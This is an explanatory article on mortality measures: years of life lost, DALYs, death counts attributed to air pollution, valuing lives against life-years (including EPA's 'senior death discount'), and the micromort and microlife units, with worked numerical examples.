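Most of the deaths that put coal at the top of the energy table come from polluted air, which is especially dangerous to people who are old or already ill. A 30-year-old miner who dies in a roof fall loses about 50 years of life, while an 85-year-old with heart disease who dies during a week of smog may lose a few months. Each adds one to a death count. Counting years of life lost instead weights each death by how much longer the person could have expected to live. This can change which hazard looks worse even when everyone agrees on who died.

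### Years lost, life expectancy and disability

The total is a sum over ages:

years of life lost = Σ d(a) × e(a)

Here d(a) is the number of people who die at age a, and e(a) is the average number of further years that people of that age live. If influenza kills 1,000 people aged 80, who had 9 years left on average, the total is 9,000 years of life lost. If motorcycle crashes kill 300 people aged 25, who had 55 years left on average, the total is 16,500. Influenza causes 3.3 times as many deaths, but crashes cause 1.8 times as many years of life lost.

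Years of life lost should be calculated from the life expectancy of people who have already reached the victim's age. According to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), American life expectancy at birth reached 79 years in 2024. That average includes people who died young, so an 80-year-old can expect roughly nine more years. Subtracting 80 from 79 would instead give an 80-year-old victim a loss of minus one year.

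Loss of life expectancy spreads the lost years over everyone exposed to the hazard:

loss of life expectancy = years of life lost ÷ number of people exposed

If a million people faced each hazard, influenza took an average of 3.3 days from each of them and crashes took 6 days. (Analysts sometimes express losses this small in microlives, of 30 minutes each.) The loss is also the difference between life expectancy without the hazard and life expectancy with it. Life expectancy at birth is the area under the survival curve:

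L = ∫ S(x) dx

where S(x) is the share of people still alive at age x. A higher death rate at any age lowers the curve from that age onwards and so shrinks the area. Rabl (2006), in *Analysis of air pollution mortality in terms of life expectancy changes*, pointed out that death rates by age determine life expectancy at every age, and the reverse, so an analyst can work with either. They can still give very different impressions of size. In 2024, CDC reported, the age-adjusted American death rate fell by almost 4 percent, while life expectancy rose from 78.4 to 79 years, or less than 1 percent.

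Neither measure includes illness that doesn't kill. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, adds it:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years lived with disability are the number of people living with a condition during the year, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). The measure comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, which began in 1991. The study's first results covered 106 conditions and 10 risk factors, according to *Global Burden of Disease 2023* (Bhutta, 2025).

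Suppose the influenza also leaves 50,000 people with fatigue that lasts a year. At a disability weight of 0.1, this adds 5,000 years and brings the influenza total to 14,000 DALYs, still below the 16,500 for crashes. At a weight of 0.2, the total is 19,000 and influenza ranks worse again. The order changes at a weight of 0.15, so the ranking depends on how bad a year of fatigue is compared with a year of life lost.

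### Choosing an age to count up to

According to *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* (Morfeld, 2004), Dempsey's 1947 article on tuberculosis was among the first to use years of life lost. Dempsey argued that the death rate was an incomplete measure, because a disease that kills many young adults, as tuberculosis did, accounts for a larger share of years lost than of deaths. In 1950, Haenszel proposed a standardised mortality rate measured in lost years of life.

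Counting lost years requires deciding how long the victims should have lived. The simplest method is to subtract the age at death from a fixed age and ignore deaths after that age. *Chronic disease mortality in rural and urban residents in Hubei Province, China* used 75, about the province's life expectancy. The National Academies' *Measuring the Risks and Causes of Premature Death* (2015) describes research on American deaths before 75, later research on deaths before 80, and a reference age of 86 in the Global Burden of Disease study. *Tuberculosis Disability Adjusted Life Years, Colombia 2010–2018* used a standard life expectancy of 92.

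Counting years of life lost instead of deaths can reverse a ranking. The table compares a heart condition that kills 1,000 people at age 70 with an industrial poison that kills 200 people at age 40.

| Age counted up to | Years lost to the heart condition | Years lost to the poison | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5,000 | 7,000 | Poison |
| 80 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Heart condition |
| 86 | 16,000 | 9,200 | Heart condition |
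| 92 | 22,000 | 10,400 | Heart condition |

The hazards change order at a reference age of 77.5 years. Raising the reference age adds the same number of years lost to every death, so the total rises more for the hazard with more deaths.

A life table avoids the sharp cut-off by giving people of every age some remaining years, but the analyst still has to choose one. *The burden of premature mortality in Poland* used a table with a life expectancy at birth of 80 years for males and 82.5 for females, so a newborn girl's death counted for 2.5 years more than a newborn boy's. If a comparison between countries uses each country's own table, the death of a 30-year-old counts for less in a country where people die young. A single table for the whole world gives a death at 30 the same weight everywhere, but it measures the loss in poorer countries against a lifespan that few people there reach.

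Some analysts also discount future years, as they would future money. *Pulmonary impairment after tuberculosis and its contribution to TB burden* gives an older Global Burden of Disease formula that allows for discounting and extra weight on certain ages. Without the age weights, a loss of L years at a discount rate r counts as (1 − exp(−rL)) ÷ r. At 3 percent a year, 55 lost years shrink to 26.9, and 9 lost years to 7.9. The motorcycle crashes then account for 8,079 discounted years and the influenza for 7,887, nearly a tie, and at 4 percent the influenza ranks worse.

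### How the leading causes of death move

Heart disease killed 683,037 Americans in 2024, cancer killed 619,812, and unintentional injuries killed 196,488, according to provisional figures in Tsai's *NCHS Provisional Report on U.S. Mortality for 2024*. Cancer overtakes heart disease in total years of life lost if the average cancer death takes about 10 percent more years than the average heart disease death. It very probably does, because cancer victims tend to be younger. Injuries would have to take about 3.2 times as many years per death as cancer to overtake it, and about 3.5 times as many as heart disease.

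Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, estimated from 1976 life tables that people who die in road accidents lose 41 years on average and people who die of cancer lose 16. If those averages applied to all injury and cancer deaths in 2024, cancer would account for 9.9 million lost years and injuries for 8.1 million. Cancer causes more than three times as many deaths as injuries do, but it would account for only 23 percent more lost years. Counting only the years lost before a lower cutoff age could easily put injuries first, because it would exclude a larger share of the years lost to cancer. But many injury deaths today are from falls among old people, so 41 years is probably too high an average for all injuries.

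*Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, the latest edition of the global study, estimates years of life lost and DALYs for 2023. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) covers causes of death. Rankings by deaths and by years of life lost can differ far more for the world than for the United States, because babies and children make up a much larger share of deaths worldwide. If years are counted up to age 92, a newborn who dies loses 92 years and an 80-year-old loses 12. By years lost, a condition that kills only newborns therefore outranks one that kills only 80-year-olds, unless the second causes at least 7.7 times as many deaths. Switching from deaths to years moves birth complications and malaria up the list and dementia down.

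Covid-19 killed mainly older people but still took many years of life. *20 million years of life lost to COVID-19* (Hamilton, 2021) reported an analysis of 81 countries that found more than 20 million years lost through 2020, or 16 per death. That implies about 1.25 million deaths. In heavily affected countries, the disease took two to seven times as many years of life as a typical influenza season, and more than traffic accidents did.

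These figures may overstate the loss because they credit each victim with the life expectancy of an average person of the same age, when many victims had illnesses that would have killed them sooner. If the true average were 10 years rather than 16, the total would fall to 12.5 million. The comparison with influenza might hardly change, because influenza also tends to kill people who are already ill, but the comparison with traffic accidents would probably change more.

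But even road victims may not have had average life expectancies. Graham and Vaupel cite an estimate by Richard Zeckhauser and Donald Shepard that puts their loss at 25 years instead of 41, after allowing for victims being frailer or more accident-prone than other people. Correcting Covid-19 deaths for existing illness but leaving other causes uncorrected would therefore bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

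### Why nobody can count the deaths from air pollution

Records list each person killed on a motorcycle as a motorcycle death, but researchers have to infer pollution deaths from death rates. The choice between counting deaths and counting years of life lost therefore depends partly on what the data can establish. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 3,094,593 American deaths in 2025. Even with perfectly clean air, all those people would have died eventually, so pollution can only have affected when they died.

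An example with three people shows the difficulty. In clean air, Ann would die at 70, Bob at 75 and Cath at 80. In polluted air, the three deaths occur at 65, 70 and 75, which could happen in more than one way.

| | Clean air | Polluted air, if it affects everyone | Polluted air, if it affects only Cath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's age at death | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Bob's age at death | 75 | 70 | 75 |
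| Cath's age at death | 80 | 75 | 65 |
| Deaths brought forward | | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life lost | | 15 | 15 |

A researcher who compares a clean town with a polluted one sees only the two lists of ages at death. The researcher can calculate from them that pollution took away 15 years of life in total, but not whether it hastened one death or three, because the lists would be the same either way. Assigning people to the towns at random wouldn't help, because the researcher still couldn't observe when each person would have died in the other town.

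*Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life* (Hammitt, Morfeld and Tuomisto, 2020) argues that, for environmental hazards in general, mortality data cannot distinguish a hazard that kills everyone a little early from one that kills a few people very early. Rabl reached the same conclusion about the total number of deaths that a peak of pollution brings forward.

Morfeld proved that researchers can estimate the total years of life lost without bias if the exposed and unexposed groups are comparable and exposure never lengthens anyone's life. But assigning those years to particular ages or causes of death requires assumptions that no data can test. In the example, data can't show whether the person who died at 65 lost 5 years or 15.

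#### What "29,000 deaths" means

*The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), by the British government's advisory committee on air pollution (COMEAP), reports both deaths and years of life lost. It estimates that fine particles from human activity had an effect on mortality in the United Kingdom in 2008 equivalent to nearly 29,000 deaths, with a loss of 340,000 years of life. It also expresses this burden as a loss of about six months of life expectancy from birth.

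To get a number of deaths, researchers usually estimate the relative risk R, which is the death rate in polluted air divided by the rate in clean air, and attribute this share of all deaths to pollution:

attributable share = (R − 1) ÷ R

COMEAP assumed that the death rate rises by 6 percent for every 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. The average British concentration from human activity was 8.97 micrograms, which gives a relative risk of about 1.054 and an attributable share of 5.1 percent of deaths. That share of roughly 570,000 deaths is about 29,000.

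The formula gives the difference between the year's deaths and the deaths that the same population would have had at clean-air rates, not the number of people who died early. If pollution does cause deaths, the number who died early could be as low as 37 percent of the formula's result or as high as the total number of deaths in the exposed population.

COMEAP set out several ways in which the 340,000 lost years might have been shared.

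| Deaths affected in 2008 | Average loss per affected death |
|---|---|
| 29,000 | 11½ years |
| Up to 200,000 | About 2 years |
| All deaths | About 6 months |

The committee thought it extremely unlikely that pollution was the sole cause of 29,000 deaths, and just as unlikely that it affected the timing of every death. It preferred the middle row because pollution contributes to many deaths from heart disease, but called that estimate speculative too.

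#### Replies in defence of the death count

Researchers who publish death counts generally accept the mathematics. Héroux, Anderson and colleagues (2017), replying to a letter by Morfeld and a co-author, defended a World Health Organization project that had quoted a number of premature deaths. They agreed that the formula can give too many or too few deaths, and said they had never meant the number to refer to identifiable people. They still considered it a "reasonable albeit ambiguous" estimate, though they preferred years of life lost. COMEAP keeps the figure but tries to avoid the misunderstanding by describing it as "an effect equivalent to" a number of deaths at typical ages.

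The death count also has practical advantages. COMEAP acknowledged that the public finds it hard to interpret hundreds of thousands or millions of life-years. And a regulator can often put a money value on cleaner air without knowing whose deaths came early. If 10 million people each face a slightly lower risk, the regulator can value the average reduction and multiply by the population. Hammitt and colleagues accept this, but caution that better information about individuals' risks could change the value.

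The critics are right that no one can know that 29,000 people died of air pollution. But years of life lost measure the damage no more precisely, since they depend on the same estimate of relative risk. COMEAP warned that all its figures could be anywhere from about a sixth to double the central estimates, which for lost years is a range of roughly 57,000 to 680,000.

#### Counting what a policy saves

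Death counts are least useful for describing a permanent improvement. Rabl explained that when pollution falls permanently, daily deaths drop at first, then return to their original level as the people whose deaths were postponed eventually die.

For example, suppose a population has 1,000 births and 1,000 deaths a year and a life expectancy of 75, so it contains 75,000 people. Cleaner air then adds half a year to everyone's life. During the transition, there are 500 fewer deaths in total, and the population grows to 75,500. After that, 1,000 people die each year again, although each lives half a year longer. An analyst who counted deaths only after the transition would find no benefit.

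For this reason, COMEAP advised against using annual deaths to assess pollution cuts. It estimated that a cut of one microgram per cubic metre would save about 4 million life-years over 106 years, or add 20 days to the life expectancy of people born in 2008.

Counts of deaths from a single cause can mislead in another way. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes a hypothetical group of workers followed until all of them have died. If an exposure raises cancer deaths from 250 to 300 in a group of 1,000, deaths from other causes must fall from 750 to 700. The exposure then appears to protect against other causes of death, but only because 50 more workers died of cancer first.

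Switching measures can also change which region appears to suffer most from pollution. By global estimates, the rate of attributable deaths is about 12 percent lower in South Asia than in Europe, but the loss of life expectancy is about 50 percent higher. A larger share of the South Asian victims are children, and poorer health care means people die younger.

#### What an average loss hides

Loss of life expectancy is an average, so it doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A loss of 20 days may sound too small to matter, and a listener could easily take it to mean that each person dies 20 days early. In the motorcycle example, the average loss across a million people was six days, but 300 of them lost 55 years each and the other 999,700 lost nothing. A hazard that shortened everyone's life by six days would have the same loss of life expectancy.

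Many people would regard the crashes as much worse, since most would give up far more to avoid dying at 25 than to avoid dying six days early at 85. Reporting the number of victims along with the average loss distinguishes the two hazards. Mortality data can't supply the number of victims for air pollution, so nobody knows which of the two hazards it resembles more.

### Cost per life and cost per life-year

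A government with a fixed budget should start with the programmes that cost least per life saved if it wants to save the most lives, or least per life-year saved if it wants to save the most years of life. According to a report quoted in *Valuing “Lives Saved” vs. “Life-Years Saved”* (2008), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, environmental and transport agencies have often counted lives, while medicine, vaccination and disease screening have counted life-years. A health ministry and an environment ministry can therefore each pick their best programmes but have no common scale for comparing them.

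Graham and Vaupel tested how much it matters whether policies are judged by lives or life-years saved. They took 57 comparisons of policy options from 35 studies of American safety, health and environmental policy, and calculated the extra cost of each extra life saved. They then divided this by the average life expectancy of the people saved to get the cost per life-year. In 13 comparisons, the programme paid for itself even without counting the lives saved. For the other 44, ranking by cost per life and by cost per life-year gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

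The rankings agreed so closely because the cheap programmes mostly prevented accidents, which kill younger people, and the expensive ones mostly prevented cancer and chronic disease. Dividing costs by life-years instead of lives therefore made the cheap programmes look relatively cheaper. The median workplace safety programme cost 189 times as much per life as the median highway programme, and 416 times as much per life-year.

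A few neighbouring programmes did change places.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diet programme against heart disease | $102,000 | $6,500 |
| Air bags, lower estimate | $117,000 | $2,800 |
| Ban on saccharin | $136,000 | $8,500 |
| Air bags, higher estimate | $300,000 | $7,300 |
| Clean Air Act limits on vehicle emissions | $1,350,000 | $105,000 |
| Air bags in cars that already have automatic belts | $1,400,000 | $34,000 |

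In each successive pair, the first programme costs less per life saved and the second costs less per life-year saved. The programmes in the last pair cost nearly the same per life, but the emission limits cost three times as much per life-year because the people they save have only about 13 years left to live, compared with 41 for car occupants.

The reversals depend on the assumed life expectancies. If road victims would have lived only 25 more years, as Zeckhauser and Shepard estimated, the higher estimate for air bags becomes $12,000 per life-year, and the saccharin ban is cheaper on both measures. A complete recalculation would also need to adjust for the frailty of cancer victims.

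Uncertainty about costs mattered more than the choice between lives and life-years. Different studies estimated the cost of requiring air bags at anywhere from nothing to $408,000 per life saved, whereas switching from lives to life-years changed the cost of preventing road deaths relative to cancer deaths by a factor of only about 2.6 (41 ÷ 16). Graham and Vaupel concluded that the debate over the two measures might be "more of theoretical interest than of operational significance" for setting priorities, but warned that their comparison was crude. Their result depends on the mix of programmes and would not hold for a set in which the cheapest ones saved old people. Influenza vaccination in care homes, for example, could rank well on cost per life saved but poorly on cost per life-year saved.

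### The "senior death discount"

Twenty-two years later, the question did come up in practice. By then, John Graham ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, and EPA had prepared a cost-benefit analysis of Clear Skies, a proposal to reduce pollution from power plants. Reason's *cost of living* (2003) reported that the analysis valued the life of a person over 70 at $2.3 million and that of a younger person at $3.7 million.

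Opponents called the difference a "senior death discount", and older people protested at public hearings. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors* includes a statement objecting that EPA had traditionally valued all lives equally and that the discount made life-saving regulations look less worthwhile. On 7 May 2003, EPA head Christine Todd Whitman announced that the agency would stop using the discount.

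EPA estimated the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion in its main analysis and $11 billion in an alternative analysis that included the discount. Most of that gap must have come from other differences between the analyses, because the discount would have reduced the benefits only to about $58 billion even if everyone saved had been over 70.

The evidence behind the discount was also weak. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* traces the discount to a 1982 British survey and reports that Graham conceded in a 30 May memo that recent data did not support it. Graham also warned in the memo, as quoted by the Federalist Society, that a simple value per life-year could seriously underestimate the benefits of rules that mainly help older people. He advised agencies to present results both per life and per life-year.

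Graham had defended the use of life-years against the criticism that it always disadvantages older people. In the Los Angeles Times article *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, he said some of his calculations had placed a higher value on older people's lives. Officials said the Clear Skies analysis included a measure that assigned a higher value to each remaining year of life for people over 65.

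The table compares these positions using the ages from the influenza and motorcycle example, a 25-year-old with 55 years left and an 80-year-old with 9. Each row starts from EPA's $3.7 million for the younger person.

| Rule | Life at 25 | Life at 80 | One year at 25 | One year at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value per life | $3.7 million | $3.7 million | $67,000 | $411,000 |
| EPA's discount | $3.7 million | $2.3 million | $67,000 | $256,000 |
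| Equal value per year | $3.7 million | $0.6 million | $67,000 | $67,000 |

The discount was much smaller than a strict count of life-years would imply, so it still valued each of the older person's remaining years nearly four times as highly as each of the younger person's. Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk*, states that at most one of three values can be the same at every age: the value per life, the value per life-year or the value per quality-adjusted life-year (a year weighted by health). A regulator who wants to treat people of all ages equally must therefore choose which of these to equalise.

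Supporters of counting life-years can argue that the measure doesn't discriminate against a fixed group, as a discount by race or sex would, because every old person was once young and benefited from the same rule. Critics reply that an 80-year-old exposed to a factory's smoke has as strong a claim to protection as anyone else, and may value nine remaining years as much as a 25-year-old values 55.

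A plain death count avoids the discount, but it isn't neutral about age. Using it to set priorities means treating the loss of nine years and the loss of 55 years as equal. Taken literally, it also makes postponing a dying patient's death by a week as valuable as saving a child, which hardly anyone believes. A strict count of years can also be hard to accept, because it ranks saving one 25-year-old, which preserves 55 years, above saving six 80-year-olds, which preserves 54.

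## Micromorts and microlives

Micromorts measure risk in deaths and microlives measure it in years of life lost, both in units small enough for everyday risks. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death, whether the person is 25 or 80. A microlife is 30 minutes of life expectancy, so the same chance of death equals more microlives for someone with longer left to live.

### Howard's price for a small risk

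Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, used the micromort in his 1980 paper *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He wanted to let people price small risks to their own lives without pricing their whole lives. He imagined a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, and asked how much money someone should demand to swallow it.

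His example was a 25-year-old man who spends $20,000 a year and expects to live another 46.2 years. The worth of a life to this man depends on c, his yearly spending, and T, the number of years he has left:

w = c × (T ÷ 46.2)²

The square means that he would need about 2 percent more spending each year to make up for a 1 percent shorter life. Howard then converted worth into utility, a score that allows for the man's dislike of gambling:

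u = −exp(−w ÷ 6,000)

If the man takes the pill and survives, he uses the payment to buy an annuity, which raises his spending for the rest of his life. The lowest payment he should accept gives him the same expected utility with the pill as without it.

For small risks, that payment is proportional to the risk, at $2.43 per micromort, so the man should accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for anything over $243. Howard recommended using this price only up to about 1,000 micromorts. In this example, the payment starts to rise faster than the risk at about 10,000 micromorts.

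Above a certain risk, no payment is enough. Death reduces w to zero and gives a utility of −1, while unlimited wealth would give a utility of almost 0. The man's present expected utility is −0.103, allowing for uncertainty about how long he will live. A pill that comes with unlimited money has an expected utility of −p, which is worse if p is above 10.3 percent. He should refuse to play Russian roulette, with its 1 in 6 chance of death, for any sum.

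Multiplying $2.43 by a million gives $2.43 million, which looks like the price of the man's life, although he wouldn't sell it for any amount. Howard chose a small unit partly to emphasise that the price applies only to small risks. In *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984), he conceded that the change of unit was only cosmetic, but suggested that appearances still matter.

The man would also pay $2.43 to get rid of a micromort. But to avoid certain death he could pay at most $363,000, the present value of all his future spending. He can consistently refuse any sum to accept certain death even though there is a limit on what he would pay to avoid it. The summary in Howard (1980), *The Theory and Application of Decision Analysis*, describes this as resolving a paradox in earlier models.

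The price varies from person to person. If the man spent $30,000 a year and his tolerance for risk rose in proportion, his price would be about $3.65. When Howard tried the method on his classes, some people's answers implied about $1 per micromort and others' implied $50. He thought only the person at risk, or someone they had chosen, should set the price, and he hoped nobody would use his method for public policy.

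Micromorts leave out injuries, so Howard added a similar unit for disability. Suppose an activity carries 50 micromorts, a 250 in a million chance of losing a leg, and a 700 in a million chance of losing a finger. The man in Howard's example considers life without the leg equivalent to 30 percent as many healthy years, and life without the finger equivalent to 90 percent as many. He should demand $606 for the combined risk, but only about $122 of that, or 20 percent, is for the chance of death, which is all that micromorts count.

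In *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, Howard (1989) recommended using micromorts to explain medical risks to patients. For comparison, he noted that Americans faced 270 micromorts a year from motor vehicles. At the 2023 rate of road deaths per resident, the figure is about 122.

### Per jump, per mile or per night

A micromort specifies the harm and its probability but not the exposure, so it needs an accompanying unit of exposure, as Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010) pointed out in *Understanding uncertainty* (*Plus*). The road figures below use British data for 2024, while most of the other figures use older data.

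| Activity | Micromorts | Per what |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycling, Britain | 11 | 100 miles |
| Walking, Britain | 3.3 | 100 miles |
| Cycling, Britain | 2.3 | 100 miles |
| Car travel, Britain | 0.3 | 100 miles |
| Scuba diving, British club members, 1998–2009 | 5 | Dive |
| Skydiving, United States, 2000–2016 | 8 | Jump |
| General anaesthetic, excluding the operation | 10 | Anaesthetic |
| Hospital stay, England, 2008–2009 | At least 75 | Day |
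| Climbing the Matterhorn, 1981–2011 | 2,840 | Attempt |
| Climbing Everest, 1922–2012 | 39,000 | Successful ascent |

A parachute jump carries a higher risk than a dive, at 8 micromorts compared with 5, but divers tend to go more than once a year. American divers insured with one large organisation faced about 164 micromorts a year, which implies about 33 dives. Their annual risk was about 20 times that of someone who makes a single charity jump.

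The Matterhorn figure is deaths per attempt, while the Everest figure is deaths per successful ascent, so its denominator leaves out everyone who turned back. If one attempt in three on Everest succeeded, the risk would be 13,000 micromorts per attempt. Everest would still be more dangerous than the Matterhorn, but by a factor of less than 5 instead of 14.

The numerator of the hospital figure includes only deaths from reported lapses in safety, about 10 a day among 135,000 occupied beds, and leaves out patients who died of their illness. Spiegelhalter and Pearson suspected that the true number of avoidable deaths was much higher.

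For leisure activities, they preferred risk per episode to risk per hour because they thought it better reflected people's choices. A skydiver decides whether to jump, but rarely how long to fall. For transport, they gave both micromorts per 100 miles and miles per micromort. Miles per micromort makes comparisons easy, although a larger number means a smaller risk. On the 2024 figures, one micromort corresponds to 8.8 miles on a motorcycle or 370 miles in a car, so an anaesthetic, at about 10 micromorts, is about as risky as an 88-mile motorcycle ride.

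A risk in micromorts can also be compared with the risk of an ordinary day. Accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008, or about one micromort per person per day. Deaths from all causes came to about 24 micromorts per person per day in 2012.

### From a hazard ratio to half an hour a day

Micromorts suit risks that kill at once. A cigarette or a burger hardly ever does, so David Spiegelhalter, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed the microlife for habits. Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Using speed of ageing and "microlives" to communicate the effects of lifetime*, habits and environment, noted that a million half-hours is about 57 years:

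57 × 365.25 × 48 ≈ 1,000,000

He took a million half-hours as roughly the length of adult life. In the English life tables he used, a 35-year-old man could expect to live another 45 years and a woman another 48. But life expectancy had been rising for decades, so he thought 55 years, or nearly a million half-hours, was more realistic.

Studies of habits usually report a hazard ratio, which is the death rate of people with the habit divided by the death rate of otherwise similar people without it. Spiegelhalter used a ratio of 2.17 for smoking 15 to 24 cigarettes a day. Converting this ratio into microlives takes three steps.

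1. Multiply a non-smoking man's annual chance of death by 2.17 at every age from 35.
2. Recalculate his life expectancy. It falls by 7.7 years, from about 45 more years to 37.3.
3. Spread the loss over the days he has left. A loss of 7.7 years over 37.3 is 0.206 days per day, which is about 5 hours, or 10 microlives.

Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day loses about 15 minutes of life expectancy per cigarette. Spiegelhalter described such a smoker as rushing towards death at 29 hours a day instead of 24.

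The microlife figure for smoking also depends on the denominator. Dividing the 7.7 years lost by the 45 that a non-smoker has left would give 8 microlives a day, or 12 minutes per cigarette. The published figure of 10 microlives is consistent with dividing by the smoker's own shorter remaining life, which is the better choice for measuring how much life is lost per day of smoking. The two methods give almost the same answer for weaker effects. A daily portion of red meat, with a hazard ratio of 1.13, shortens a man's life by about one year in 45, or roughly half an hour a day.

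For a hazard ratio r between 0.75 and 1.3, the daily loss is about 10.9 × ln(r) microlives for men and 9.3 × ln(r) for women. A 10 percent increase in the annual chance of death therefore means losing about one microlife a day.

| Daily habit or condition | Microlives a day, for men |
|---|---|
| Smoking 15 to 24 cigarettes | −10 |
| Being 5 kg overweight | −1 |
| Watching two hours of television | −1 |
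| First alcoholic drink | +1 |
| Each further drink, up to six | −½ |
| First 20 minutes of moderate exercise | +2 |
| Next 40 minutes of exercise | +1 |
| Five or more servings of fruit and vegetables | +4 |
| Being male rather than female | −4 |
| Living in 2010 rather than 1910 | +15 |

In the exercise rows, the average effect differs from the marginal effect. An hour of exercise gains 3 microlives, an average of 1 per 20 minutes, but the first 20 minutes gain 2 and each later 20 minutes gains only 0.5.

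### Effective age

Spiegelhalter (2016), in *How old are you, really?*, converted hazard ratios into years of age instead. A person's effective age is the age of a typical healthy person with the same risk. In England and Wales, the annual chance of death rises by about 10 percent with each year of age between 30 and 95, doubling roughly every seven years. A habit that multiplies the risk by r therefore has the same effect as t extra years of age, where:

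1.1ᵗ = r

Multiplying a person's annual risk by r is equivalent to adding t = ln(r) ÷ ln(1.1) years to their age, or about 10 × ln(r). In this paper, Spiegelhalter used a ratio of 2.20 for smoking 20 cigarettes a day, which adds about 8 years. A 35-year-old who smokes that much has the same annual risk as a healthy 43-year-old, and a 60-year-old has the same risk as a healthy 68-year-old.

The added years don't depend on the person's age if the habit multiplies the risk by the same factor at every age and the healthy risk rises by a fixed percentage each year. Under those conditions, they are also the same whether the analyst compares risks over one year or ten. But the effect of smoking, measured as extra deaths per year, grows enormously with age.

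Effective age also explains why smoking shortens life expectancy by nearly 8 years. If a 35-year-old smoker has the risks of someone 8 years older at every future age, he can expect to live about as many more years as a healthy 43-year-old. This is slightly less than 8 years short of what a healthy 35-year-old can expect, because surviving from 35 to 43 slightly raises a person's expected age at death.

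### Acute and chronic risks

Spiegelhalter and Pearson compared an acute risk, such as a parachute jump, to a ticket in a million-ticket lottery in which the winner dies. Survivors can throw the ticket away after the draw, and the risk doesn't carry over to the next day, whereas smokers have to keep every ticket and enter them all in each later draw, so their danger grows.

A skydiver who jumps every week accumulates risk, but past jumps don't make the next one more dangerous, whereas past cigarettes do raise a smoker's future risk. A micromort can therefore describe one jump, while a microlife describes a day of a long-term habit. Spiegelhalter cautioned that microlives don't apply to a single exposure, because nobody knows what damage a few cigarettes do.

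### Converting one unit into the other

An acute risk can still be expressed as a loss of life expectancy:

expected loss = chance of death × years of life left

For someone with 57 years left to live, one micromort reduces life expectancy by a millionth of 57 years, which is 30 minutes, or one microlife. For someone with 9 years left, it reduces life expectancy by 4.7 minutes, or about a sixth of a microlife.

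| Person | Risk | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|---|
| In the early twenties, 57 years left | 5 micromorts | 150 minutes (5 microlives) |
| Aged 80, 9 years left | 20 micromorts | 95 minutes (3.2 microlives) |

The older person has four times the chance of dying but loses less life expectancy, because the younger person has more than six times as many years to lose.

The conversion also allows a rough comparison between smoking and skydiving. A 35-year-old man with 45 years left loses about 24 minutes of life expectancy per micromort, so the 5 hours he would lose per day of smoking are equivalent to nearly 13 micromorts. At 8 micromorts a jump, he would have to make about three jumps every two days to lose life expectancy as fast. Only the average losses are equivalent, because the skydiving loss falls entirely on the few who die, who each lose decades.

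Converting between the units shows an inconsistency in British public spending. By older figures, the National Health Service values a microlife at about £1.70, and the Department for Transport will spend about £1.60 to prevent a micromort. For someone with 57 years left to live, a micromort equals about one microlife, so the two amounts are nearly equal. For someone with 9 years left, a micromort is worth about 27p at the health service's rate, so the transport department would spend about six times as much to remove the same risk.

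### A year's normal risk as a unit

In a 2020 *BMJ* article, Spiegelhalter compared the danger of Covid-19 with "normal" risk, a person's chance of dying from any cause in an ordinary year. Catching the virus added slightly more than a year's normal risk for people over 55 and less for younger people.

Years of normal risk worked as a unit because the risk of death from infection and the normal risk of death both rise steeply with age. Estimates from late 2020 put the risk of death from infection at about 100 micromorts at age 25, 4,000 at 55 and 150,000 at 85, a 1,500-fold range that no single number of micromorts could describe. If normal risk rises by 10 percent with each year of age, it grows about 300-fold over the same 60 years. Measured in years of normal risk, the risk from infection therefore varied only about fivefold.

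Infection adds to the risks people already face. In the 1980s, Morrall put an 80-year-old American's chance of dying in an ordinary year at 8.3 percent. At that rate, an infection that adds a year's normal risk raises the chance to about 16 percent. A listener who took "a year's normal risk" to mean "no more than usual" would miss the doubling.

Comparing hazards with normal risk also changes which look worst, because the baseline depends on age. Spiegelhalter put the annual risk of death for a 10-year-old in England and Wales at less than 100 micromorts, so a hazard that exposes 10-year-olds to 100 micromorts more than doubles their risk for the year. A hazard that exposes 80-year-olds to 1,000 micromorts is ten times as likely to kill, but on Morrall's figure it adds only about four days of normal risk. A parent would probably be more alarmed by the relative increase for 10-year-olds, while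 a hospital planning for deaths needs the absolute risk, which is higher for the 80-year-olds.

### Averages, causes and precision

When Howard presented his 1980 paper, he valued the average American's yearly risk of dying in a fall, 100 micromorts, at $243 for the 25-year-old in his example. An audience member objected that about 90 percent of people who died in falls were 65 or over. If nine in ten Americans were younger than that, the younger group's average risk was about 11 micromorts, worth $27. Howard agreed and said that people should use the probability they believe applies to them, while remembering that everybody thinks he is a better driver than everybody else.

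Spiegelhalter and Pearson made the same concession about their own figures, offering them as a starting point for judging a particular case. For microlives, Spiegelhalter recommended saying that, on average across many people with a lifelong habit, each burger seems to take 30 minutes off their lives. That is accurate, but a headline would probably leave out that the figure is an average and assumes a lifelong habit.

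Averages can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. One online calculator, based on nearly 500,000 British volunteers, compares each user's chance of dying within five years with the population average. Most of that average risk comes from the few people who are already ill, so almost everyone gets an effective age well below their real one, often by about 10 years. Spiegelhalter suggested comparing users with healthy people, or with the median risk instead of the mean.

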